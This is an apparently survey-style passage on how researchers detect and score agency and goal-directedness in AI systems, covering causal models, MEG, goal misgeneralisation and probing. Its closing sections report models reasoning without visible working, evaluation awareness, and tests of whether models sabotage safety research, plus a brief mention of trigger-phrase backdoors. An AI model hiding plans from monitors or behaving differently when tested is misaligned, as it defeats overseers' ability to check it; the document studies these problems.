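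If the researcher instead leaves the mouse's choice out of the model, the mouse's position becomes the decision. The mouse ends up on the right 75% of the time when most of the cheese is there, and on the left 75% of the time after the cheese moves. It then looks like an agent that picks the better square only three times out of four, because the model includes the effects of the ice in the mouse's policy.

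### Whether agency depends on the observer's choices

These errors raise the question of whether a correct choice of variables exists. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any judgement about agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that the observer makes beforehand. They start from a common view that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They then argue that judging each of these conditions requires a separate choice:

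- **Boundary.** A person using a stick could count as an agent with or without the stick.
- **Source of action.** Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues' point that the answer depends on which variables the model includes.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The observer needs a principle for excluding goals like this.
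- **Adaptation.** A thermostat that switches on in the cold changes its output, but it follows the same rule throughout. The observer has to decide which changes count.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes a similar view of goals and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

The argument that such choices are needed is persuasive, but the answers aren't arbitrary once people agree on the choices. A car's speed also depends on a reference frame, yet two people who use the same frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, two researchers who agree on the variables and on what counts as a change of policy will both find that the mouse adapts and the device does not. But physics has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency. They describe their argument as philosophical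 and leave a proof and a precise definition of frames to future work.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a limited result about moving from a detailed model to a coarser one that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. If all the detailed mechanisms behind a variable are fixed, and the coarser model keeps all the information about the variable's causes, then the variable can't be a non-trivial agent in the coarser model.

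Omitting a cause of behaviour from a model can make a fixed rule look like a change of policy. Suppose a device always turns towards the smell of cheese. A model that includes the smell shows that this rule stays the same when the cheese moves. Without the smell, the model shows only that the device goes left more often after the cheese moves left.

In the online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton said he expected that a change to coarser variables would still leave at least one agent, even if the number of agents changed. The paper more cautiously says that the choice of variables may affect whether the algorithms find any agents. The thermometer example fits Kenton's expectation, because each choice of variables led to a decision and a utility. But his expectation doesn't cover the choice of which variables are mechanisms, and MacDermott and colleagues found that this choice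 alone could determine whether the algorithms detected an agent.

The online critic went further and denied that the paper gives a valid way to discover agents from data. The critic argued that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it or observe it separately from the variable it controls. On this view, the arrows between mechanisms describe someone's beliefs about a system, and the method is a way to build models of agents. The critic also thought that agency comes in degrees, and that "consequentialist" would be a less loaded term for what the paper defines.

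In reply, Everitt softened his remark that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant. He said it matters that experiments could detect agents in principle, because this helps to ground people's thinking even when nobody can run the experiments. The paper partly answers the criticism by requiring a clear way to measure and change every mechanism. When researchers can retrain software under new rules, its mechanisms are more than a modeller's invention. The objection is much stronger for an economy or a species, because the required experiment may not be possible even in principle.

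Everitt also suggested distinguishing "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves, from systems whose apparent purpose comes from evolution, design or training. He thought humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but that an ant probably would not. The mouse in the example would also qualify, since it learns where the cheese has gone, but an ordinary thermostat would not, since its designers would have to adapt it.

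## Scoring how goal-directed observed behaviour is

Kenton and colleagues' algorithms need experiments to label each variable as a decision or not. A less demanding approach starts from a record of what a system did and measures how much better we can predict that behaviour if we assume the system was pursuing a goal. This follows Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Since the improvement in prediction can be small or large, this approach treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

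### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. One treats the system as a device, with a rule for how it reacts to each input. The other treats it as an agent with a specific goal that mostly takes the actions that best serve that goal.

Physics directly predicts the parabola a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe by its goal or by its mechanism. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

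Orseau and colleagues give each kind of description a prior probability of one half and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many descriptions of that kind. In the tests, a triangle moves around a maze containing four coloured balloons. Under an agent description, the triangle tries to reach one of the balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. Under a device description, each move depends on the triangle's last move and what is directly in front of it. These combine into 24 possible situations, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible rules without mistakes.

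The table shows minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description gives to a path, so lower is better.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heading for magenta, then switching to green | 64.49 | 30.30 |
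| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The difference of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allow goals to switch occasionally. With a fixed goal, the agent figure would be 92.14 and the path would count as a device's.

For the random path, the calculation gives a 92% probability of a device. But guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, which is better than either description. Comparing the two descriptions doesn't reveal that neither fits, and a player who considers only two wrong types of opponent has the same problem.

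Kenton and colleagues' objection that a choice between two actions leaves nothing to compress applies even to long records. Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses left or right without seeing anything first, and its goal could be on either side. If it goes right T times in a row, Orseau and colleagues' formulas give the record a probability of 1/(T + 1) under both kinds of description, because an unknown tendency to go right leads to the same predictions as an unknown success rate at pursuing a goal on the right. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at 50% however long the record is.

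Their other objection is that a system can be optimal by accident. In the maze tests, the experimenter could dictate the triangle's moves, so the triangle need not have been seeking anything. A wind-up toy that happened to make the same moves would also get odds of 940 to 1. Orseau and colleagues present the result as an observer's subjective probability. On that reading, the toy is not a counterexample, because the goal summarises its path well. But the probability is then weak evidence that the toy would change course if someone moved the balloon.

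### Comparing a goal with random choice

MacDermott and colleagues don't need a list of possible mechanisms. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility, with some noise, than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a policy π and a utility U, in the settings they compute,

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σₜ ( log π_β(dₜ | sₜ) − log(1/mₜ) ) ].

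Here dₜ is the action at step t, sₜ is what the system observes before choosing, and mₜ is the number of available actions. The average E_π is over the system's actual behaviour. The parameter β sets how sharply the model policy π_β pursues U. For a single decision, π_β chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), the logistic rule used in quantal response equilibrium. It is the most random policy that achieves a given average utility, so using it requires as few assumptions as possible about the system beyond that average.

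Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80% of the time. Let its utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model moves towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which is 0.8 when β = log 2. This is the best-predicting value, and the average log-probability of the mouse's actions is then

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random choice gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the score is 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

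| Moves towards the cheese | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in nats | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The score measures evidence against random choice. Over 20 decisions, a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time typically produces odds of about 47 to 1 in favour of the goal, and one that always does so produces about a million to 1. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that reliably finds it, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give avoidance a negative score instead.

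Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always finds the cheese would look more goal-directed just because the analyst had doubled the utilities. The model would give each of the mouse's choices a probability of 0.88 with utilities of ±1, and 0.98 with utilities of ±2.

### Longer tasks and unknown goals

In a Markov decision process, each action affects the next state of the world, and each state brings some utility. The model policy then has to take later choices into account. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the value of each action by working backwards from the last step:

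Qₜ(d | s) = E[ Uₜ + (1/β) log Σ_d′ exp(β Qₜ₊₁(d′ | s′)) ],

where s′ is the next state and d′ is an action available there. When β is large, the logarithmic term is close to the value of the best next action. The model chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Qₜ).

The algorithm starts with a guess for β, computes this policy and compares its average utility with the system's. It raises β if the system does better than the model, lowers β if the system does worse, and repeats. For the mouse, a first guess of β = 1 gives the model an average utility of 0.76. The real mouse gets 0.6, so the algorithm lowers β until it reaches log 2. The objective has a single peak, so the search cannot get stuck at the wrong value.

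If the analyst doesn't know the utility function, the algorithm can also search for the one that best predicts the behaviour. When a neural network represents the utility function, this search may stop at a local maximum, so the resulting score is only a lower bound on the true score.

In both cases, the algorithm needs more than a record of the system's actions, because it must also run other policies in the same environment to find out what they would have achieved. The analyst therefore needs a simulator or some other way to experiment on the environment, but doesn't have to intervene on the system itself.

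MacDermott and colleagues tested the method in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it upwards. The goal is worth 10 per step, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. In one experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and scored an optimal policy for each goal size.

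| Squares in the goal | Score with the true utility | Best score found with an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With the true utility, the score mostly falls as the goal grows, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of pursuing the goal. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the goal it was optimised for. A high score for the best-fitting utility therefore doesn't mean that the method has found the true one. In the first row, the search found no utility that scored as well as the true one, probably because it stopped at a local maximum.

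Another experiment added random actions to an optimal policy. With randomness set to 10%, the score was 2.4 with the true utility, while the best score with an unknown utility was 26.1. At 50%, the two scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The scores with the true utility were probably low because the added mistakes were as common beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas costly mistakes are rare under the model. The model can only fit a few disastrous steps by making the whole policy nearly random. The score therefore depends on the assumed form of mistakes as well as on the goal.

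### Utilities that fit anything

A constant utility fits any behaviour, just as all-zero payoffs fit any play. MEG gives a constant utility a score of zero because a model with that utility predicts random choice. A utility scores well only if it rules out some actions as well as allowing the ones the system took.

A utility can also fit behaviour too closely. Suppose a mouse ignores the cheese and goes left when the wall is blue and right when it is red. A utility of 1 for following this rule, and 0 otherwise, predicts every move and gets the maximum score. The same construction works for any deterministic policy. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, doubt that such a goal would often be a useful explanation, but their framework cannot rank it below a more useful one.

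*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) sets conditions on a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. The internal states must change as beliefs should when new information arrives, and the actions must be optimal given those beliefs and the goal. This tests whether the system is consistent with the interpretation, but does not measure how much the goal helps with prediction.

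MacDermott and colleagues solve this by making the utility depend only on chosen target variables, which exclude the system's own actions. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utilities to try: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or doesn't care. The mouse that follows the wall's colour finds randomly placed cheese half the time, so it scores zero on all three.

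This works only if the targets don't reveal the actions. If a device always sets off to the right on an icy floor, it ends up there 75% of the time. With its position as the target, a utility function that rewards being on the right predicts every choice, so the device gets the maximum score. If the analyst leaves out the variable that a system's goal depends on, the score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a system may be goal-directed even without such evidence.

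Another solution is to penalise complicated goals. In the most general version of Orseau and colleagues' method, every program that could produce the behaviour counts as a device, and longer programs get less weight. But a program can contain a planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the length of the planner. This limits how strongly the evidence can favour an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which makes the answer depend on how the observer values computing time.

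In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) consider how many reward functions fit a policy, since every policy fits at least one. Their score is the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. They train a classifier to estimate this ratio. If a policy has a 90% chance of having come from a reward function, its score is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A stricter version uses reward functions that are close to zero in most states, which should favour policies that look far ahead.

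The test used 10,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, and policies with higher scores did so less often. This fits goals drawn at random, most of which require moving to another state. A system whose goal was to stay where it was would therefore look less goal-directed than it is.

### What a high score leaves open

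Two mice can both score 0.19 for different reasons. One may always try to reach the cheese but misjudge its location a fifth of the time, while the other knows where it is but often doesn't try. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that consistent failure can come from limited ability rather than the lack of a goal, so they examine a model's internal activations as well as its behaviour.

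*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates ability from effort by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and 1 means it does as well as it can. If both mice find the cheese 80% of the time and chance is 50%, the mouse whose poor judgement limits it to 80% scores 1, while the mouse that could always succeed scores (80 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.6 on a linear scale. This method requires separate tests of ability, and underestimating ability would make a system appear to use its abilities fully when it doesn't.

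The opposite approach is to measure ability alone. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), precise, measurable definitions of "goal" and "belief" are still missing, but researchers can measure time horizon in the meantime. An AI system's time horizon is the highest task difficulty at which it still succeeds about half the time.

Even a perfect score may not single out one goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system that can affect a target only through an intermediate variable scores at least as highly for that variable as for the target. On the icy floor, where the mouse can't see the cheese but has learned that it is usually on the right, always going right scores 0.69 both for wanting cheese and for wanting to be on the right. If the cheese's side varies and the mouse can see it, a mouse that always follows the cheese still scores 0.69 for wanting cheese but zero for preferring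 one side. Variation in what a system observes can therefore help distinguish between possible goals, as an experiment would.

MEG also measures behaviour only under the conditions in which it occurred. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest that measuring MEG under interventions, similar to Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test, might distinguish true goals from those that just happen to fit the observed behaviour.

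Knowing a system's goal exactly may not be enough to predict what it will do after a change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximise recovery. There are five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. A cures one of those two kinds and B cures both. Each treatment cures one of the other three kinds. The AI therefore prefers B, which cures three kinds in total, to A, which cures two.

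Suppose doctors now give everyone a second drug that ensures good blood pressure. The table shows two beliefs the AI could have about what happens next, both consistent with everything it has seen.

| | Treatment A cures | Treatment B cures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, under either belief | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the second drug, under the first belief | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the second drug, under the other belief | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

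Even with unlimited data from before the change, an observer who knows that the AI wants patients to recover can't tell which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues derive exactly when the data can rule out a choice. With the same cure rates among patients with good blood pressure, the AI would be certain to choose B if more than two-thirds of patients had good blood pressure before the change. Behavioural data are therefore most useful for predicting the effects of changes that resemble common past conditions.

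Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose disturbing the system as well as watching it. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and is meant to help hold AI systems accountable. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, the purpose score depends partly on whether a goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect the system. This can detect a system that gives up its goal easily. But a device that always goes right is also very hard to redirect, so the test has to distinguish a stable goal from stable movements. The lowest level of purpose is for purely reactive behaviour. This fits AlphaGo's policy network poorly, because its moves are reactive but easy to summarise with a goal.

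### Whether the score belongs to the system

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that no score of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, such a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their examples concern goals that the system can't affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, every route is equally good, so a measure that only checks whether behaviour is optimal can't distinguish wandering at random from searching. The same problem arises for a stone that can't move, and for a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. MEG gives zero in all three cases, because a goal that makes every available action equally good predicts behaviour no better than random choice does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all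 behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This is true, but only in the sense that no behaviour provides any evidence of the goal.

Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. If these always occur together, no score can separate them. An experimenter could offer protein without cheese, but there would always be a further distinction to test. This limits any claim to have found the one true goal. It matters less for prediction, since goals that agree in every situation of interest predict the same behaviour there.

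They also object that these measures treat a system as if it were alone. If two mice are racing for the same cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or can't smell the cheese well. Whether a mouse's behaviour counts as pursuing the cheese then depends on its rival's policy, which may in turn depend on the mouse's own. An analyst can hold the rival's policy fixed and compute MEG as before, but the score then applies only against that policy. Letting both mice adapt means solving a game, which soon becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows.

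The researchers they criticise already accept much of the conclusion. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, and MacDermott and colleagues base MEG on Dennett's view that goals are justified by their usefulness. Anyone who reports the mouse's score of 0.19 therefore has to state which utility, variables, environment and model of mistakes it depends on.

Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could help select among such choices. This would favour a description of the mouse that includes the cheese over one that omits it, but only for the conditions in which someone has tested the predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard instead recommend simulating many interacting systems and watching for features such as persistence, without assuming internal goals, though they accept that the existing scores can be useful in suitable settings. A simulation would show how behaviour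 changes in context, which a single score does not show, but researchers would still have to decide what counts as persistence and which disturbances to try.

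## Testing neural networks for agency

Kenton and colleagues could work out how their mouse would respond to every experiment because its world has only three variables, each with one mechanism. Researchers have no such short list of variables and mechanisms for a trained neural network, and they often can't predict how it will respond to a change.

### The cost of testing every arrow

Algorithm 1 rules out an arrow between two variables only after trying every setting of all the others. Forty two-valued variables, including mechanisms, form 1,560 ordered pairs. For each pair, the other 38 variables have 2³⁸ settings, or about 275 billion. At one setting per second, ruling out a single arrow would take about 8,700 years. Retraining a neural network after each change to its environment would take even longer.

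Random sampling requires far fewer tests if the effect is common. If changing one variable affects another in 1% of settings, testing 300 randomly chosen settings will reveal the arrow with 95% probability. If the effect appears in only one setting, any practical sample will almost certainly miss it. Neural networks can have dependencies this rare. For example, an attacker can train a network to behave normally unless its input contains a particular phrase.

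Researchers who can read a system's software can skip many of the tests. If the program never passes one quantity to the part that computes another, there is no direct arrow from the first to the second. Reading the code helps with the parts that people wrote, such as the code that calculates rewards, but it helps much less inside a trained network, where most units in one layer can affect most units in the next.

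### Choosing what to measure and change

Someone testing an AI coding assistant could treat each word it writes, each command it runs, or each finished program as a variable. Kenton and colleagues recommend that there be a clear way to measure and change each variable and its mechanism, that a variable's possible values cover every outcome without overlapping, and that no variable's value logically rule out a value of another. "All tests pass" and "number of failing tests" break the last rule, because nobody can set the first to "yes" and the second to 3 at the same time.

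This advice rules out some bad choices but leaves many good ones. If the researcher records whether the tests pass but not whether the program works, passing the tests will appear to be the assistant's goal. An assistant that wants a working program would produce the same results as long as the tests were reliable. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to think to include both variables and then make the tests unreliable.

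Changing the mechanisms requires access that many researchers lack. A company that trains a model can change the rewards and retrain it, although this is expensive for a large model. An outside tester can usually change only the prompt, the tools and the simulated environment.

### Frozen policies

Most neural networks stop learning when their developers finish training them and freeze their weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. On Kenton and colleagues' account, a frozen network is generally not an agent, just as a thermostat considered apart from its designers is not, but its training process is. They accept that considering a system's creation may seem inconvenient, but argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. The label doesn't measure ability or danger. A frozen chess network isn't an agent on this account because it would keep playing ordinary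 chess if the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game, but it can still beat almost anyone under the normal rules.

Language models complicate this account because they can adapt without any change to their weights. Suppose a model repeatedly presses button A or button B to earn points, and its context (the text it can currently read) includes the results of earlier presses. If A earns points 80% of the time and B 20%, the model may settle on A. If the researcher swaps these probabilities, the model may switch to B once its context shows A failing more often.

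Whether a language model with frozen weights has changed its policy depends on what counts as the policy. The rule that turns the whole transcript into the next button press stays the same, but the rule for pressing a button in a single round changes in response to the results of earlier rounds. Kenton and colleagues use the second description for the mouse, which adapts between trials although its way of learning may stay the same. By the same standard, the language model can be an agent while it has a record of past results. Without that record or another form of memory, it returns to its original behaviour.

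### What a fair test would change

A fair test would change the consequences of the model's actions without changing its instructions. If a researcher tells the model to press B and it does, this shows only that it follows instructions. If the instruction remains "earn as many points as possible" and B starts to earn the most points, a switch to B is better evidence that the model responds to consequences.

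The model also needs information about the change. A model that keeps pressing A after a secret swap may do so simply because it has no information about the swap. The table compares three ways to provide this information.

| How the model finds out | What a switch to B would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt describes the new payouts | The model can act on a description of consequences | It may not believe the description, or may suspect a test |
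| The context includes results from new rounds | The model can learn from consequences | It needs enough rounds and has to try both buttons |
| Researchers train it again | The training process adapts | The result doesn't show what the frozen model would do |

The test is too easy if the researcher tells the model in the prompt that B is now better, because a simple program that presses whichever button is described as "better" would also switch. The researcher could instead say that B opens a door with the points behind it. The model would then have to connect the action to its result, and the researcher could vary the connection in ways the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

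The researcher could tell the model that the buttons no longer work and then swap the payouts again, to check that the payouts matter because of what pressing a button achieves. The theorem behind the discovery method assumes that an agent always chooses the same way between equally good options. Language models often violate this assumption because small changes in wording can affect their answers. If a model presses A 80% of the time with one wording and 65% with an equivalent one, a 15-percentage-point shift after a change in payouts is weak evidence of adaptation. The researcher would need to try several wordings for each condition and look for a difference larger than the wording alone produces.

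As with the actor and the critic, it can be unclear how many agents to count in a system that combines several models. Suppose one model writes a plan and another carries it out, and the researcher tells only the planner about a change in conditions. If the second model's actions adapt usefully, the planner must have passed on something about the change. If the second model adapts only when the researcher informs it directly, the two are not working together in this respect, even if they appear to act as one when both are informed.

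### Whether language models use their abilities

A language model might fail to adapt because it cannot work out the better action, or because it doesn't put in the effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* distinguishes these explanations by testing parts of a task separately.

In one task, a model has three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single measurement is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 measurements by about 0.2 cm.

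In a separate task, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and his co-authors used its errors to simulate how tall a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task. They then scored its actual towers on a scale from 0 (random choice) to 1 (full use of its ability).

Picking two blocks at random from a set of 6, 8 and 9 cm gives an average total of 15.3 cm. If a model would average 16.8 cm by making full use of its measuring ability but averages 16.2 cm, it achieves 0.9 cm of a possible 1.5 cm improvement over random picking and scores 0.6.

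Models also had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, first by stating the split and then by building the towers. In the building version, 20% of actions were replaced at random, and the model sometimes received an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A fourth task combined measuring, planning and building.

The tests covered eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30 runs per model on every task and subtask for each number of blocks. Most models didn't fully use their abilities, and their most common failure was taking too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use, and the results could not rule out that they reached it. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

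The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that they measure something more general than skill at one puzzle. But the method assumes that the larger task needs no ability beyond those tested separately. If a model measures one block well but loses track when comparing five, its failure would look like a lack of effort. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how fully current models use their abilities.

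Persistence was harder to interpret. In another test, a tower of blocks kept falling and the model could either start again or give up. Trying again could show commitment to the goal. However, Everitt and his co-authors note that language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so in a related measuring task they couldn't tell whether the model was repeating itself deliberately or was stuck.

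All these goals came from the prompt, so a high score shows that a model works hard at an assigned task, but not whether it has other goals or would adapt if its actions had different effects.

### What an adaptable agent must know

An agent that adapts well to many changes must have information about how its environment works. This is why Richens and Everitt's proof in *Robust agents learn causal world models* can recover causal structure from an agent's responses.

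Suppose the cheese is on the right with some probability p, which the researcher doesn't know, and the mouse moves without slipping. In a share q of trials, the researcher puts the cheese on the left instead. The mouse knows about this and chooses the better side. Going right now finds the cheese with probability (1 − q)p, so the mouse should switch to the left when this falls below one half. If it switches when q reaches about 44%, then

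p = 0.5 / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.9.

The researcher has learned where the cheese usually is without looking at it, because the mouse needed this information to switch at the right point. With more variables, the researcher needs more kinds of change, but the switching points still provide equations about the environment.

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a related result for agents that can pursue many multi-step goals. The researcher changes the agent's goal and sees which of two options the agent chooses, without needing to change the environment.

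Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. The researcher asks the agent to press it ten times and choose one of two targets, at most r openings or more than r. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A capable agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 6 and "at most r" when r is 7. The researcher can infer from this switch that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, the range narrows to about 0.69 to 0.70.

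An agent that can handle longer goals therefore reveals a more accurate model of its environment. If it can pursue only immediate goals, its choices may not reveal these probabilities at all. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it performs reasonably close to the best possible level on every goal in the set. Language models working on open-ended tasks don't clearly meet these conditions.

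These theorems show that an observer can reconstruct a network's model of the world from its choices, but not where the network stores that model or in what form. Having a model of the world is also different from having goals. In the door example, the researcher supplied the goals.

### Goals that agree in training

Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network can keep its skills in a new environment but use them for an unintended goal. They called this "goal misgeneralisation". In one experiment, they trained a network to play a video game with a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the character often ran past it to the end.

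"Get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same behaviour in every training level, so no amount of data from those levels could distinguish them. A measure of goal-directedness such as MEG could give both goals the same high score. Moving the coin separates them, but the result is compatible with other goals too. The network's goal might be to reach the end, or it might only have learned to keep moving right and jump over obstacles. Putting the end of the level on the left could distinguish these, but a network that had never seen such a level might fail whatever its goal.

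This example also shows why it matters whether the training process counts as part of the agent. If Langosco and colleagues retrained the network with the coin in different places, its behaviour would adapt to the coin, so an experiment on the network and its training together would identify the coin as the goal. An experiment on the frozen network alone would show it still running to the end of the level. Both results could be correct, but only the second describes what the deployed network will do.

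### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also look for goals and plans in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right.

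"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" identifies 11 groups of activations that track the location of the cheese in a network that steers a mouse through mazes. Changing these activations partly controlled where the mouse went, even though the cheese had not moved. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network used the information. But the mouse's attraction to the top right also affected its route, so the internal signal for cheese doesn't show that cheese was the network's only goal.

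Other studies have found signs of planning. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, without the search algorithm that normally helps it choose a move. A probe trained on the network's activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network favored a single line of play. Disrupting activations on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice.

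In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to target squares. Nobody had programmed it to plan, but they could use probes to read the routes along which it would push the boxes. When they changed its activations to represent a different route, the network often followed that route. These experiments show that both networks compute something about future actions before taking the next one. They do not show that either network would adapt to a new objective, since a network with frozen weights can plan well towards the only goal it has learned.

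Arghal and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence for language models. They vary the environment and the structure of the goals, and use probes to decode what a model believes about its surroundings and which steps it plans to take, before and after it reasons. They can then check whether an action makes sense given those beliefs. Suppose a model turns left when the goal is on the right. If the probes show that it believed the goal was on the left, the turn comes from a false belief and isn't evidence of a different goal. This interpretation depends on the probes, which can find information that the model doesn't use.

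In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers, or probes, to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Both simple and more complex probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal with too many different sets of weights for a probe to recognise it.

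The experiment supports caution about reading goals from raw weights, but it is weak evidence against the other methods. Running the small networks on examples from both tasks might have distinguished them easily. Mini and colleagues also studied activations in a single network and tested their interpretation by changing those activations. Still, a probe that works on one network may fail on another. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow might have no internal representation of cheese.

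Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning is becoming a less complete record of their plans. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which many of the properties that help people monitor AI systems had weakened. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this could also make a plan that never appears in its written reasoning.

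### When a model recognises the test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test much as it does elsewhere, which may not be true if the model can tell it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They separately examined whether the models could distinguish a test from real use and how readily they did so. Both matter because a model might recognise a test without ever mentioning it.

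AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网科技.

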